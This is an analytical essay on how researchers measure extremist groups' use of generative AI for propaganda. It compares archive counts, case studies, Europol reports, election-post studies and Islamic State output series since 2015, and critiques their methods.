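An archive of AI-made propaganda can grow even if extremists' output stays the same. If extremists post 100,000 items a year, 2 per cent of them made with AI, and analysts see a tenth of all items and recognise half of the AI ones, the archive gains 100 AI items. If better search tools and more practice let the analysts see a fifth of all items the next year and recognise three quarters of the AI ones, the archive gains 300. To distinguish growth in AI use from better detection, a monitoring group would have to publish how many hours it searched, where it looked, and how many items it saved in all.

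Tech Against Terrorism's *Beyond 10,000 URLs* reports that analysts in the 30-day exercise of 2025 mostly used keyword searches on large public platforms, and that the work wasn't technically difficult. They concluded that the amount they could find had "no maximum". If so, the monthly count measures how hard they looked, and a second team of the same size might have found another 10,000. The exercise did show that a great deal of terrorist content was easy to find, and that 26.3 per cent of it was still online when the organisation wrote up the results.

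No newer AI total has followed. None of the headlines in Tech Against Terrorism's *Dispatches* up to July 2026 announces one, and the organisation's main AI publication that year was a benchmark testing whether AI models give usable help to terrorists. Its *Understanding Hash List Sizes* gives 53,990 for the verified archive and 213,512 for hashed pieces of content, but does not single out AI.

The closest thing to an update is Hadley's judgement. In the July 2025 interview he said that terrorists were using the internet much as they had for a long time, with some improvement in how they produced content, and that "we haven't seen a big shift with AI". He was most worried about the trend towards propaganda personalised to draw individuals towards violence, which AI makes easier, but he put it at 0.01 per cent of activity. He presumably meant "very little" rather than a measured figure, and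 he was referring to personalised content, not to everything made with AI.

His view carries some weight because he had previously been more alarmed, telling Wired in November 2023 that extremists might be using AI to defeat hash-sharing within about six months. A frightening number would also have been useful to him, since his organisation competes for grants and he complained in the interview that funders want "talking points". But he also had a reason to play AI down, because he was arguing that the fuss about it distracts from simpler problems, such as the 400 or so websites that his team believes terrorist groups run themselves.

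### Collections since 2024

*AI Caliphate* (Criezis, 2024) is more transparent about its method than the archives are. Criezis collected 286 AI-generated or AI-enhanced images that pro-IS accounts had created or shared. She started with keyword searches for public pro-IS accounts on Instagram and noticed that the same cartoons of masked fighters appeared on different profiles. She traced the cartoons to one person by looking through the lists of accounts that these profiles followed. Supporters had asked this person about AI in public comments, and the replies confirmed both who had made the pictures and that AI was involved, which is better proof than visual inspection could give.

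That one creator accounts for 215 of the 286 images, or 75 per cent. As Criezis concludes, the count shows how much a single dedicated supporter can publish with AI tools, but it is much weaker evidence about IS supporters in general. If a platform had deleted the account a month before she began, she might have found about 70 images and written a quite different article. If she had looked only at Instagram, she would have seen 31 of this person's posts, because the other 184 were on Pinterest, Pixiv and Facebook. Some of the 215 images may be versions of the same picture, since the creator partly hid IS flags on some platforms and left them clear on others.

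Some of the images may not be propaganda, either. An account that posted fundraisers for people in camps in eastern Syria supplied 28 of them, none original or explicitly pro-IS. Another account supplied nine, only one of them explicitly pro-IS. Leaving out the 36 doubtful images would shrink the collection by about an eighth. Criezis found executions in 44 per cent of the full set, terrorist attacks in 33 per cent, and the IS flag in 45 per cent.

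Criezis also recorded that many other supporters praised the pictures, especially those they took to be original, but some complained that such images were un-Islamic. The people who had posted the pictures replied that images were acceptable if they showed no faces. Most of the main creator's newest images contained only the flag, which Criezis thinks may have been a response to the criticism. Comments like these suggest that religious objections can influence what supporters make, but people who comment are a small and unrepresentative part of an audience.

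The AI news bulletins of 2024 attracted far more attention. In the first, an AI-generated presenter announced that March's Crocus City Hall attack in the style of a television newsreader. US officials attributed the attack to Islamic State Khorasan, the IS branch based in Afghanistan. Similar bulletins about the branch's attacks in Afghanistan followed that spring. They showed that someone with no studio, camera or willing presenter could imitate a news programme. Journalists covered the first bulletin because it was new, but a tenth would have been routine, so press coverage is a poor guide to whether the bulletins became a lasting practice. Settling that question requires a count of issues over time.

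Moustafa Ayad's *25 years after 9/11, al-Qaeda remains perennially online* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) describes how al-Qaeda supporters marked the anniversary of the attacks. They posted clips from a new official al-Qaeda film and praised Osama bin Laden and his deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri. Some paid homage to al-Zawahiri, who had been dead for four years, with AI-generated versions of him. But the campaign also relied on the film and on months of preparation across messaging services, and supporters would surely have marked the date without AI. Ayad points out that al-Qaeda's web presence was at its largest in 2008, long before image generators were available, when the group ran 5,600 sites and was adding about 900 a year.

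The largest collection is *Artificial Intelligence and the New Era of Terrorism*, a report that MEMRI (2025) published in November. It draws on monitoring by two of the institute's projects between 2022 and 2025 and describes notable uses of AI by groups including IS, al-Qaeda and Hezbollah. Swindle (2025), in *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals*, writes that the report runs to 117 pages and that MEMRI presents it as the most comprehensive research on the subject. The report mainly argues that nobody can predict the biggest threats, and that jihadists have learned to use chatbots to brainstorm new ideas. Past cases cannot confirm or refute the first claim because it concerns the future.

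Two months earlier, Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He agreed that several groups had experimented with generative AI, mostly to improve things they were already doing, but he described their adoption as relatively slow and looked for reasons why. Wells and MEMRI largely agree on which cases are genuine but disagree about how many to expect after three years. A list of notable uses can't settle this, because it would grow every year whether adoption was slow or fast. Choosing between the two views would require knowing how many groups and media outlets had the chance to use AI, and how many of them did so regularly.

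### What a case proves and what it leaves out

A well-documented case proves that a use exists and usually identifies who was behind it, as with the main creator Criezis describes. Cases also show the latest date by which a practice had begun. The first known bulletin shows that IS supporters could make one by March 2024, but someone may have made an earlier one that no analyst saw. A later start date in one country or movement than in another may therefore only mean that fewer people were watching.

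Case reports are a poor guide to how often extremists use AI, because analysts choose cases for being unusual. MEMRI selects notable uses, and an editor will choose the first AI presenter over the fiftieth AI-translated newsletter. This exaggerates novelty and understates routine use. The uses that are hardest to spot, such as translation and editing, are also the least likely to become cases. The subtitled al-Naba reading that Bolpagni reported became a case only because the person sharing it named the tool.

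Analysts also find more material on platforms that are easier to search. Criezis worked with public accounts, and Tech Against Terrorism believes that messaging apps hold far more AI material than it has archived. If so, the archives undercount AI material, but nobody knows by how much, and the undercount could change from year to year as supporters move between open and closed platforms.

Groups that ignore AI leave no record of having done so. The Soufan Center (2024), a security research organisation in New York, noted that some terrorist groups were turning to simpler technology, from pagers to paragliders, to avoid surveillance. Collections of AI cases would not include these groups, so someone who read only such collections would probably overestimate how common AI adoption is.

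Repetition adds to this impression. The pro-IS technical support guide and the al-Qaeda posters from the 2023 briefing reappear in the Jerusalem Post's article and in Criezis's introduction. The same might happen with newer cases, such as al-Qaeda sympathisers' training efforts. MEMRI described a chatbot book, and ADF Magazine (2026) mentions an AI workshop by an al-Qaeda-linked media group, also in February 2024. If the same group was behind both, the two reports cover two events but only one adopter, and counting articles or even cases would overstate the number of users.

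The effect of AI-generated propaganda on viewers is the hardest thing to establish from these sources. A case report may give a view count or quote admiring comments, but without a comparison group it can't show what viewers would have watched instead, or whether they would have liked an AI-generated cartoon as much if it had been drawn by hand.

### Europol's annual reports

Europol, the EU's police agency, has access to evidence that monitoring groups lack. Its yearly terrorism report combines figures on attacks and arrests with assessments from member states' police and security services. In the *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2025*, which covers 2024, Europol wrote that the use of generative AI for propaganda and hate speech had reached "unprecedented levels", especially on the far right. ThreatBeat repeated the phrase in its headline, *Europol warns of online cult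 communities and unprecedented levels of AI-generated propaganda*, but almost any level of use would have been unprecedented for such a recent technology.

A year later, in its *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2025, Europol noted "a gradual increase" in jihadists' use of AI for propaganda and thought the growing number of young people in the movement might explain it. AI had also given right-wing extremists new opportunities to make content on a large scale. Left-wing and anarchist extremists were divided about the technology, though some had probably used it. The change from "unprecedented" to "gradual" doesn't mean that growth slowed, because "unprecedented" applied mainly to the far right and "gradual" to jihadists.

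Europol also found that much of the AI-generated material consisted of hate speech and content that is offensive but legal, because most AI tools are trained to refuse to produce illegal content. Counting only material that meets the legal definition of terrorist content would therefore miss much of what extremists make with AI, but counting all hateful AI images would include many made by people with no link to a violent movement.

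Europol reports that official IS propaganda output stayed low in 2025, with a few videos and no speech from the leadership. Al-Azaim, the most prominent pro-IS outlet, declined sharply after a Turkish-Pakistani operation led to the arrest of one of its core members. That arrest seems to have affected its production more than any technology did. Meanwhile, content by independent users, many of them young, kept increasing. They typically cut together official footage, news clips and video game scenes and set them to jihadist hymns or speeches, which needs only ordinary editing software. AI tools would be most useful for this kind of content, but much of it may have been made without them.

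None of these judgements includes a count of AI items, though Europol had the material to produce one. In 2025 the agency and national authorities assessed 81,862 pieces of suspected terrorist content online, which led to 61,412 referrals to 99 hosting companies. They assessed a further 7,219 pieces as racist or xenophobic. If the reviewing officers had also recorded whether each piece appeared to be AI-made, Europol could have published the AI share of a known total and repeated the measurement the following year.

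## The share of extremist posts that are AI-generated

Many published counts of AI-made posts leave out the total number of posts, which is needed to calculate a share. ISD's *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025) draws on 883 far-right posts with AI content. Those posts would be about a tenth of the accounts' output if the accounts had published 9,000 posts over the same period, and about a thousandth if they had published 900,000. Rankings by number of AI posts have the same weakness. The University of Amsterdam's *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) reports that researchers flagged 192 posts with AI visuals in ten days of monitoring the Dutch municipal elections, and that the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, produced the most. A party can lead such a ranking because it uses AI in most of its posts, or because it posts a lot.

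The share also depends on whether it is calculated from all posts or only from images. If an account publishes 100 posts, ten of which include an image, and AI made two of those images, AI's share is 2 per cent of posts but 20 per cent of images. Researchers use both denominators, so some shares look ten times higher than others only because they are shares of images rather than posts.

### Seven British accounts

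The most useful count of extremists' AI-generated posts that also gives a total number of posts covers the British extreme right on X. In *Exploiting the Algorithm*, an article for the research network VOX-Pol, Sibley and Bowes counted the AI-generated posts of seven groups and activists up to 9 May 2025. X had made Grok, its built-in chatbot and image generator, free to British users in December 2024.

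| Account | Who it is | Counted from | AI posts | All posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain First | Anti-Muslim group founded by former British National Party members | 1 January | 27 | 1,192 | 2.3% |
| Tommy Robinson | Former leader of the English Defence League | 22 March | 16 | 818 | 2.0% |
| Patriotic Alternative | White nationalist group | 9 January | 4 | 212 | 1.9% |
| Active Patriot | "Migrant hunter" who harasses asylum seekers in hotels | 1 January | 7 | 775 | 0.9% |
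| Homeland Party | Splinter from Patriotic Alternative | 1 January | 4 | 551 | 0.7% |
| Steve Laws | Homeland Party council candidate | 11 February | 4 | 934 | 0.4% |
| Truth Hurts | "Migrant hunter" | 1 January | 0 | 182 | 0% |
| Total | | | 62 | 4,664 | 1.3% |

The standard error of a share p among n posts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.0133 × 0.9867 / 4,664), or about 0.17 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of 1.33 per cent, is about 1.0 to 1.7 per cent. The zero for Truth Hurts means little, because an account that used AI in 1.3 per cent of its posts would still have about a 9 per cent chance of showing none in 182.

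The interval covers only sampling error, and probably understates it. Sibley and Bowes counted every post in each window, so the formula makes sense only if those months are a fair sample of how the accounts usually behave. The formula also treats each post as independent, but AI posts came in bursts. One burst, on 2 February, came from Britain First promoting a rally in Nuneaton. A few more or fewer rallies in the spring could have changed the total by more than the interval allows.

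The interval also does not account for mistakes in recognising AI. Sibley and Bowes write that most of the content had no label, which made it hard to confirm whether it was AI-generated, and they mark the figures for Homeland and Laws as only "potentially" AI. Without those eight posts, the share is 1.2 per cent. If they recognised only half of the AI posts, the true share was about 2.7 per cent. If they mistook 1 per cent of the human-made posts for AI, those errors alone would account for 46 of the 62 posts counted as AI.

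Robinson's 818 posts also span seven weeks while Britain First's 1,192 span more than eighteen, so the total gives more weight to late spring than to January. If AI use was growing, Robinson's 2.0 per cent and Britain First's 2.3 per cent are not directly comparable. There is also some doubt about what counts as an AI post. A second burst, on 7 May, came from Britain First's leaders posting about their use of the Grok chatbot, which they accused of left-wing bias. Those posts are about AI, and it is a stretch to call them propaganda made with it.

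The choice of accounts probably matters most. Leaving out Britain First lowers the share from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent. All seven accounts belong to prominent figures or organisations, so the count would miss posts by their supporters, such as the images of Robinson as King Arthur and Robin Hood that Sibley and Bowes describe. The seven also fit a wider definition of extremism than "violent extremist movement". One is a political party and another is a man who stood for the local council, so the 1.3 per cent doesn't measure what terrorist groups do.

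Choosing sources because they contain AI content causes a worse problem. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2025) identified 66 distinct AI images among 900 connected with /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. That 7.3 per cent is not the AI share of /pol/, because more than 800 of the images came from an X account known for reposting the board's memes and AI pictures, and the rest came from discussion threads dedicated to AI images. Both sources should hold far more AI content than the board as a whole. However, the study kept only images that a detector scored above 0.85, which would have removed some genuine AI images and lowered the share. The 66 images are still good material for studying themes, and more than a quarter of them contained antisemitic content.

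### Far-right parties in Germany and the Netherlands

Election researchers have worked with much larger sets of posts. For *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*, Kruschinski and Votta (2026) collected 68,994 Facebook and Instagram posts from the four weeks before the German federal election of 23 February 2025. The posts came from more than 5,000 accounts belonging to 37 German parties, their branches and their candidates. A commercial detector, Sightengine, scored every image and video still on a scale from 0 to 1. Trained coders then checked everything that scored 0.1 or higher, and could consult captions, comments and image searches.

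| Party | AI posts | All posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative for Germany (AfD) | 497 | 7,146 | 7.0% |
| Seven other major parties | 267 | 59,872 | 0.4% |
| Partei des Fortschritts | 88 | 158 | 56% |
| Die Heimat (formerly NPD) | 39 | 75 | 52% |
| Bayernpartei | 37 | 131 | 28% |
| 26 other minor parties | 17 | 1,612 | 1.1% |
| All 37 parties | 945 | 68,994 | 1.4% |

These shares are lower bounds. The coders removed false alarms but did not see the images that the detector missed, and in a test on 2,115 images it missed about 18 per cent of AI-generated ones at that threshold. Dividing by 0.82 to correct for this raises the overall share from 1.4 to about 1.7 per cent and the AfD's from 7.0 to about 8.5 per cent. The miss rate may vary by party, because slogans and logos laid over a picture make detection harder.

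The same pair also compared Germany with the Netherlands. Their paper in *Zeitschrift für Politikwissenschaft* covers nearly 65,000 posts from more than 3,000 accounts during the two countries' 2025 elections, according to *Grok Chose Reform* by the newsletter writer endhitz. This must be a different dataset, since the German study alone has more posts. AI visuals appeared in 1.3 to 1.4 per cent of posts in both elections, and over 55 per cent of the AI content came from the far right (the AfD in Germany and the PVV in the Netherlands). A separate HEIO survey of the Dutch election, which EUobserver covered, also found few AI posts.

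The 55 per cent is the far right's share of AI content, whereas the question for propaganda is AI's share of far-right content. Both can be calculated from the German table. The AfD published about 10 per cent of all the posts and 53 per cent of the AI ones, yet the researchers found no AI visuals in 93 per cent of its posts. Knowing only that most AI election content came from the far right could lead readers to overestimate how much the party used synthetic images.

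These parties also differ from violent extremists. The AfD has seats in the Bundestag, and Kruschinski and Votta class it as populist radical right. Die Heimat, a neo-Nazi party, is more extreme, and AI made or helped make the visuals in half its posts, but it published only 75 posts in four weeks. The study covers official party accounts and, as Kruschinski and Votta acknowledge, leaves out activists and informal networks. That gap matters more for studying extremism than for studying elections.

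Ideology does not fully explain the pattern either. The heaviest user was the Partei des Fortschritts (Party of Progress), which isn't a far-right party, and the Bayernpartei, which campaigns for Bavarian independence, came third among parties with more than a handful of posts. Of the 29 minor parties, 22 had no AI posts and three supplied 164 of the group's 181, even though image generators can help any small party that can't pay a designer. With numbers this small, one or two people running an account can determine a party's share, and the same is likely true of small extremist groups.

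The share of the AfD's posts that are AI-generated depends on which accounts are counted. Geise, Luther and colleagues (2025), in *A new face of political advertising?*, examined the Instagram profiles of the major German parties and their youth organisations in the six weeks before the same election. They classified 68 of 1,868 images as AI-generated, or 3.6 per cent (the paper gives 3.8), and 39 of the 68 were the AfD's. AI images made up nearly half of the AfD's posts in this sample, against 7 per cent across its accounts in the larger study. The most likely explanation is that Kruschinski and Votta included local branches and individual candidates, who post more photographs of market stalls and meetings. Geise and colleagues also looked only at Instagram. A researcher who follows only an extremist group's main channel might likewise find a share several times higher than one who also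 follows its members.

### How much AI content ordinary users post

These shares mean little without a comparable figure for other users. Chen and colleagues' data on the 2024 US election provide one for X. Their model gave a usable answer for 90.5 per cent of 2.46 million images and classified 12 per cent of those as AI-generated. That is roughly 275,000 images, or about 1.1 for every 100 of the 24.7 million posts. Correcting for false alarms lowers the share to 9 per cent and the rate to about 0.8 per 100 posts.

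One in ten of the users who shared any AI images accounted for 80 per cent of those images. If extremist posting is similarly concentrated, a sample of seven accounts could easily miss the heaviest users or consist largely of them.

Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran a detector over 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025. It flagged 7.9 per cent on X, 3.3 per cent on Reddit and 2.2 per cent on Bluesky as AI-generated. They call everything it flagged a deepfake, although many of the non-political ones were simple logo edits or overlays. Tested on images from the same collection, the detector correctly identified 77.9 per cent of the AI ones and 99.2 per cent of the real ones. This implies a true share on X of about 9 per cent, close to the corrected American figure, though the two studies used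 different detectors in different countries.

The share can be much higher on TikTok, at least in search results, where Stanusch and colleagues found AI imagery about a quarter of the time. They avoided hashtags that refer to AI, but chose topics such as Trump and the pope partly because AI images on those subjects had already gone viral. Over 80 per cent of the TikTok items came from accounts that specialise in mass-producing AI content. The share on Instagram was far lower, at 4.9 per cent according to the report's text, or 2.8 per cent (19 of 690 results) according to its counts by country. Because an algorithm ranks search results, they show what users are likely to see, but can't give the AI share of all uploads.

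### Whether extremists use AI more

On X, the British accounts had 1.3 AI posts per 100, and the American election discussion had between 0.8 and 1.1 AI images per 100. The difference is small, and the periods and methods differed. The American data end in September 2024, before Grok became free. A program classified the American images, whereas Sibley and Bowes also counted video and examined far fewer posts.

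Measuring AI's share of only the posts with images could reverse the result. Only about 8 per cent of the American posts included an image. If the seven British accounts used images as rarely, AI's share of their image posts would be about 17 per cent, above the American figure of 12 per cent. If half of their posts had a picture or video, which seems more plausible for campaigners, the share would be under 3 per cent. Sibley and Bowes do not report how many posts had images, so it is unclear from their count whether these accounts are more likely than other users to choose AI pictures.

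The Canadian study compares people on the same platform in the same week. Across all three platforms, 9.2 per cent of images from right-leaning accounts were AI-generated, against 3.9 per cent from left-leaning ones, a ratio of more than two to one. Much of that gap comes from where people post. Most of the left's images were on Bluesky, where AI images are rare in both groups and the left's share was slightly higher than the right's (1.95 against 1.71 per cent). On X, the shares were 9.7 per cent for the right and 6.5 per cent for the left, a ratio of one and a half. Similarly, if a study compared extremists on Telegram with ordinary users on Instagram, a difference between the platforms could look like a difference between the groups.

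Even the gap on X concerns ordinary voters. Livernoche and colleagues used a language model to classify each account's political leaning from five recent posts, a method that does not distinguish conservatives from neo-Nazis. The model could not determine the account's leaning for about a third of the images on X.

The German gap is much larger, at 7.0 per cent for the AfD against 0.4 per cent for the other major parties. But the comparison group is unusually restrained. Several established parties had signed an agreement to label AI content and avoid synthetic impersonations, and they risk more embarrassment than a private user does if caught faking a picture. The study is good evidence that a far-right party used AI visuals more than its mainstream rivals did. It has no data on ordinary Instagram users, so it can't show whether the AfD used AI visuals more than the average German on the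 platform.

All of these comparisons concern the right, and they can't be assumed to hold for jihadists. Some IS supporters object to AI images on religious grounds, which could lower the share of posts that are AI-generated. People who expect platforms to delete their posts may want replacements that are easy to make, which could raise it. ISD's collection of supporters' videos can't show which effect is stronger because it includes only videos made with AI.

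## Output before and after generative AI

To find out whether extremists publish more than they did before generative AI, researchers need a count from the earlier years, made by rules that others can repeat later. Comparing extremists with other users at one moment doesn't show an increase over time. No such earlier count exists for most extremist movements. The main exception is the official media of IS, which several researchers began counting in 2015, when the group still held large parts of Iraq and Syria.

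### Official Islamic State releases

Zelin (2015), in *Picture Or It Didn’t Happen*, collected official IS output in the week of 18 to 24 April 2015 by following three people who shared it on Twitter. He found 123 items, including 77 picture galleries and 24 videos, but may have missed one or two because Twitter kept closing the accounts. Winter (2015), in *Documenting the Virtual ‘Caliphate’*, searched daily for the hashtags that IS used for its releases over the 30 days from 17 July to 15 August 2015, and recorded 1,146 items. Many were radio bulletins that IS broadcast in several languages. Winter merged these into one audio and one written entry a day, which cut the total to 892.

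The output Zelin counted in one week is equivalent to about 527 items per 30 days. Compared with that rate, output had grown by 69 per cent by the summer using Winter's merged total, or 117 per cent using his raw total. Anyone comparing the years before and after AI translation faces the same choice on a larger scale. If a model translates one bulletin into ten languages, an analyst could record ten items by counting every version or one by merging them.

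Some of the growth in 2015 was real. Zelin (2015), in *The Decline in Islamic State Media Output*, counted photographs of non-military subjects, such as markets and road repairs, because he reasoned that IS would keep photographing attacks whether or not it held territory. The group released 2,321 such photographs from Syria between January and March, 3,762 between June and August, and 2,750 between September and November. Zelin first suspected the autumn decline because archiving the material was taking him less time each day.

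The longest series comes from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. *Communication Breakdown* (Milton, 2016) counted 249 official visual releases (videos, picture reports and single photographs) in January 2015, 761 in August 2015 and 194 in August 2016. Its sequel, *Down, but Not Out* (Milton, 2018), put the August 2015 peak at 754 and counted 44 releases in June 2018, 94 per cent below that peak.

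Milton and Winter worked separately, so their figures for the summer of 2015 can be checked against each other. About 85 per cent of Winter's 892 items were photographs or videos, or roughly 758 in a month, which is very close to Milton's count. The match is partly luck, because the two periods overlap by only half and Winter included material from Amaq, a news agency that IS ran without formally acknowledging it, while Milton did not. Still, it suggests that neither missed a large part of the output.

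Videos cost the most to make, and their number also fell. Nanninga (2019), in *Branding a Caliphate in Decline*, archived every official video from July 2015 to June 2018, again excluding Amaq. There were 526 in the first year, 151 in the second and 95 in the third. The average length rose from about 10 minutes to 18 and then fell to 12, so total running time at first fell less steeply than the number of videos, from 90 hours to 46 and then 19. Al-Naba declined less than most of the group's media, but it too shrank, from sixteen pages an issue to twelve in November 2017.

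The best available figures for the years just before ChatGPT are counts of Amaq's videos, which IntelCenter compiles for a commercial database and reports in *Islamic State's (IS) Amaq News Audio/Video Releases Down 6% in 2022* (2023). They are a reasonable stand-in for the rest of the official output, because Milton also collected Amaq's videos from November 2016 and found a correlation of 0.96 between the two monthly series, though that relationship may have weakened since. Amaq released 61 videos in 2022. IntelCenter gives 80 for 2021, but this is probably a mistake, because it also reports one video every 5.62 days in 2021 and a 6 per cent fall in 2022, both of which imply about 65. The company describes the rate from 2019 to 2022 as fairly stable.

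| Period | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 April 2015 | 123 | All official releases, one week | Zelin |
| 17 July–15 August 2015 | 1,146, or 892 after merging | All official releases, 30 days | Winter |
| August 2015 | 761, later 754 | Visual releases, without Amaq | Milton |
| August 2016 | 194 | Visual releases, without Amaq | Milton |
| June 2018 | 44 | Visual releases, without Amaq | Milton |
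| July 2015–June 2016 | 526 | Videos, without Amaq | Nanninga |
| July 2017–June 2018 | 95 | Videos, without Amaq | Nanninga |
| 2022 | 61 | Amaq videos only | IntelCenter |
| 1 January–29 May 2023 | 5 | Amaq videos only | IntelCenter |

Official output had therefore been low for several years when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Comparing output after that date with a 2015 baseline would show a collapse that had happened long before the AI era. The number of Amaq videos fell again in the first five months of 2023, to a rate of about 12 a year.

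The series also shows that output can change sharply without AI. It tripled between January and August 2015. In *Terror, Online and Off*, Winter and Ingram (2018) tracked IS output through the end of 2017 and found that it fell by more than 50 per cent in October, then by 17 per cent in November and 23 per cent in December, before rising by 68 per cent in January. If September's output is set at 100, December's was at most 32 and January's at most 54. An analyst who started counting in December would have reported a surge in January, although the group was publishing about half as much as in September.

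### Supporter outlets and the far right

All of these counts leave out supporters, who have produced more of the material since IS lost its territory. The closest thing to a baseline for supporters' output is a list of outlets. CTC Sentinel's *Teenage Terrorists and the Digital Ecosystem of the Islamic State* describes an incomplete list of 93 unofficial IS groups and outlets, catalogued in early 2025. By September 2026, ISD had counted more than 107 in its ongoing census of unofficial IS media.

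The difference of 14 or more, an increase of at least 15 per cent, is weak evidence of growth. Researchers who keep looking will find outlets that existed all along, and ISD's total includes partly defunct ones. The census also counts producers, so an outlet that issues one poster a year counts as much as one that publishes every day. If AI let each outlet double its output, the total would not change.

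It would also miss most of the AI material that ISD found. According to ISD, established supporter outlets mostly follow similar design standards, copying each other or the official media, but the AI videos came from 71 TikTok accounts, many of them run by people with no outlet behind them. GNET's *Create, Share, and Support* (2026) calls a related kind of material "no-brand" propaganda, because it shows well-known jihadist figures or symbols without a media group's logo. Milton counted an item only if it carried an official logo or came from an official account. These rules were designed to exclude unofficial material, so they would leave out most no-brand videos, the format that has grown most visibly.

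The far right lacks a series of this kind because it has no central producer. Researchers could count IS releases because the group ran its media as a bureaucracy, with a central department, thirty-odd provincial offices that branded their work, and a few recognised channels that released it. IS even published monthly and annual statistics on its media production, which Nanninga used to check his archive for gaps. People post neo-Nazi memes anonymously and others crop and repost them, so no one can say how many originals there were or when a collection is complete.

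Researchers can instead follow a fixed panel of far-right accounts, as Sibley and Bowes did with seven, and go back to earlier posts to build a baseline. But a panel of accounts that are prominent today leaves out those that were active in 2021 and have since closed, which makes earlier output look smaller than it was. Platforms also delete posts and suspend users, so only some of the old posts survive. X restored Tommy Robinson's account in November 2023, after a ban of more than five years. A count of his posts on X would rise from zero to hundreds a month in the first year after ChatGPT's release, for reasons unrelated to AI.

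### Other reasons why output changes

The loss of territory explains most of the decline in official IS media. Nanninga's clearest example is the group's most productive media office, which covered the province around Mosul. It released about five videos a month until January 2016, when French jets reportedly bombed its headquarters. It released one in February, and its output recovered to three or four a month before falling again after the battle for Mosul began in October. Over the three years of the study, IS lost more than 95 per cent of its land, including the towns, courts and markets that its videos used to show. Milton counted 100 media workers whose deaths IS announced between July 2015 and mid-2018, though many may have died as soldiers or in strikes aimed at other targets.

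Milton lists several further causes, including money, recruitment, pressure from platforms and perhaps a decision to keep a low profile, but does not try to separate them. Winter and Ingram think the long decline happened mainly because IS had less to make propaganda about and fewer people to make it. They suspect the sudden drop of late 2017 had a more specific cause, such as the forced move of a media headquarters in Syria, but say the evidence is not conclusive. In NATO StratCom COE's *Daesh Propaganda, Before and After Its Collapse* ("Daesh" is another name for IS), Winter later compared the 2015 archive with one from mid-2019 and found that output had fallen to about a tenth of its former level. Every bulk count described here found a decline, although a few analysts have disputed that there was one.

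Fewer attacks probably mean fewer attack videos. BBC's *What happened to IS in 2023?* (2023) reports that IS claimed 838 attacks in the first eleven months of 2023, against 1,811 in the same months of 2022, a fall of more than half. The number of Amaq videos fell more steeply over the same period. If AI tools had made each video easier to produce, the drop in attacks would have hidden the effect on output.

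Moderation can reduce propaganda output or only make it harder to find. In November 2019 Europol and Telegram removed large numbers of IS channels and accounts from Telegram, then the group's most important platform. Winter had collected the whole 2019 archive from a single supporter-run network there, so anyone who repeated the method a year later would have had to look elsewhere and might have mistaken the loss of that source for a drop in output. IS media workers seem to have kept producing, since Amaq's rate of release barely changed between 2019 and 2022. McCafferty (2025), in *Islamic State Propaganda Evolution Since October 7*, describes what replaced Telegram as a patchwork of websites, encrypted apps and chat forums that the group or its supporters host themselves. Researchers now have to search more places to find the same number of items.

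Arrests have had a clearer effect in the AI period. Europol's account of the decline of al-Azaim, the outlet that supports the Islamic State's Khorasan branch, fits with *Al-Azaim Media Foundation’s Future Trajectory Amid Declining Propaganda Output* (Basit and Mok, 2025), which reports that its English magazine missed April, May and July 2025 and that its Turkish channels stopped altogether. Basit and Mok attribute this to arrests in four countries, the removal of two websites that hosted and distributed the material, and a social media company's action against encrypted channels. Most of what al-Azaim still put out was translations and old material, with little new comment on events such as the war between Israel and Iran. Translation and repackaging are the tasks AI makes easiest. Al-Azaim no longer produced much original writing, and chatbots don't seem to have filled that gap, although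 Basit and Mok don't say whether anyone tried to use them for it.

Wars, by contrast, increase output by giving propagandists a subject. McCafferty describes how IS drew on the war in Gaza after October 2023 in editorials, claims of responsibility and a call for attacks in the West. He also reports more German-language content and more German translations by supporters, alongside a run of attacks in Germany. The spread of AI translation could explain this increase, but so could a decision to concentrate on Germany. Counting German texts alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Counting texts in other languages as well might help, because AI translation would be expected to increase output even in languages of little strategic interest.

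Easy-to-use editing software is the alternative cause that is hardest to separate from AI. CapCut, a free video editor from the company that owns TikTok, launched in 2019, took off in 2023 after a web version appeared, and had more than 700 million monthly users by 2026. GNET's article shows IS supporters using it to cut and decorate no-brand videos and sometimes to share them inside the app. Its growth coincides almost exactly with that of generative AI, so a change in supporter videos after ChatGPT's release could also reflect the spread of CapCut. CapCut also now includes AI features, so a video made in it may contain anything from no generated material to a great deal.

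The quality of official IS propaganda also fell, but most of the drop came before generative AI could have caused it. Zelin cited a specialist in visual communication who thought that most provincial videos were already getting worse in 2015, and Nanninga noticed more recycled footage and computer-generated imagery as IS lost territory. McCafferty finds that official releases since 2019 have often been shorter and less polished. A researcher who compared a slick IS film from 2015 with an AI clip from 2026 would see a real drop in quality, but could wrongly attribute the earlier decline to AI.

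### Before-and-after comparisons

The simplest way to estimate AI's effect is to compare an outlet's output before and after it adopts AI. However, the difference also includes the effects of everything else that changed over the same period. A better method, difference-in-differences, uses a similar outlet that did not adopt AI to estimate how output would have changed without it.

Take a hypothetical pair of supporter outlets that each publish 40 items a month. One starts using AI and goes to 60. The other does not, and goes to 50, perhaps because a war has given both of them more to write about. The before-and-after comparison gives an effect of 20 items a month. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the second outlet from the change in the first:

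effect = (60 − 40) − (50 − 40) = 10

The estimated effect of AI is therefore 10 items a month, half of the apparent increase. The other 10 would probably have come anyway.

This depends on the assumption that the two outlets would have changed by the same amount if neither had adopted AI. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the two moved together for a long time beforehand. This makes the assumption more believable but does not prove it. For example, two IS provincial offices might have passed such a check throughout 2015 and then diverged in January 2016, when one of them was bombed.

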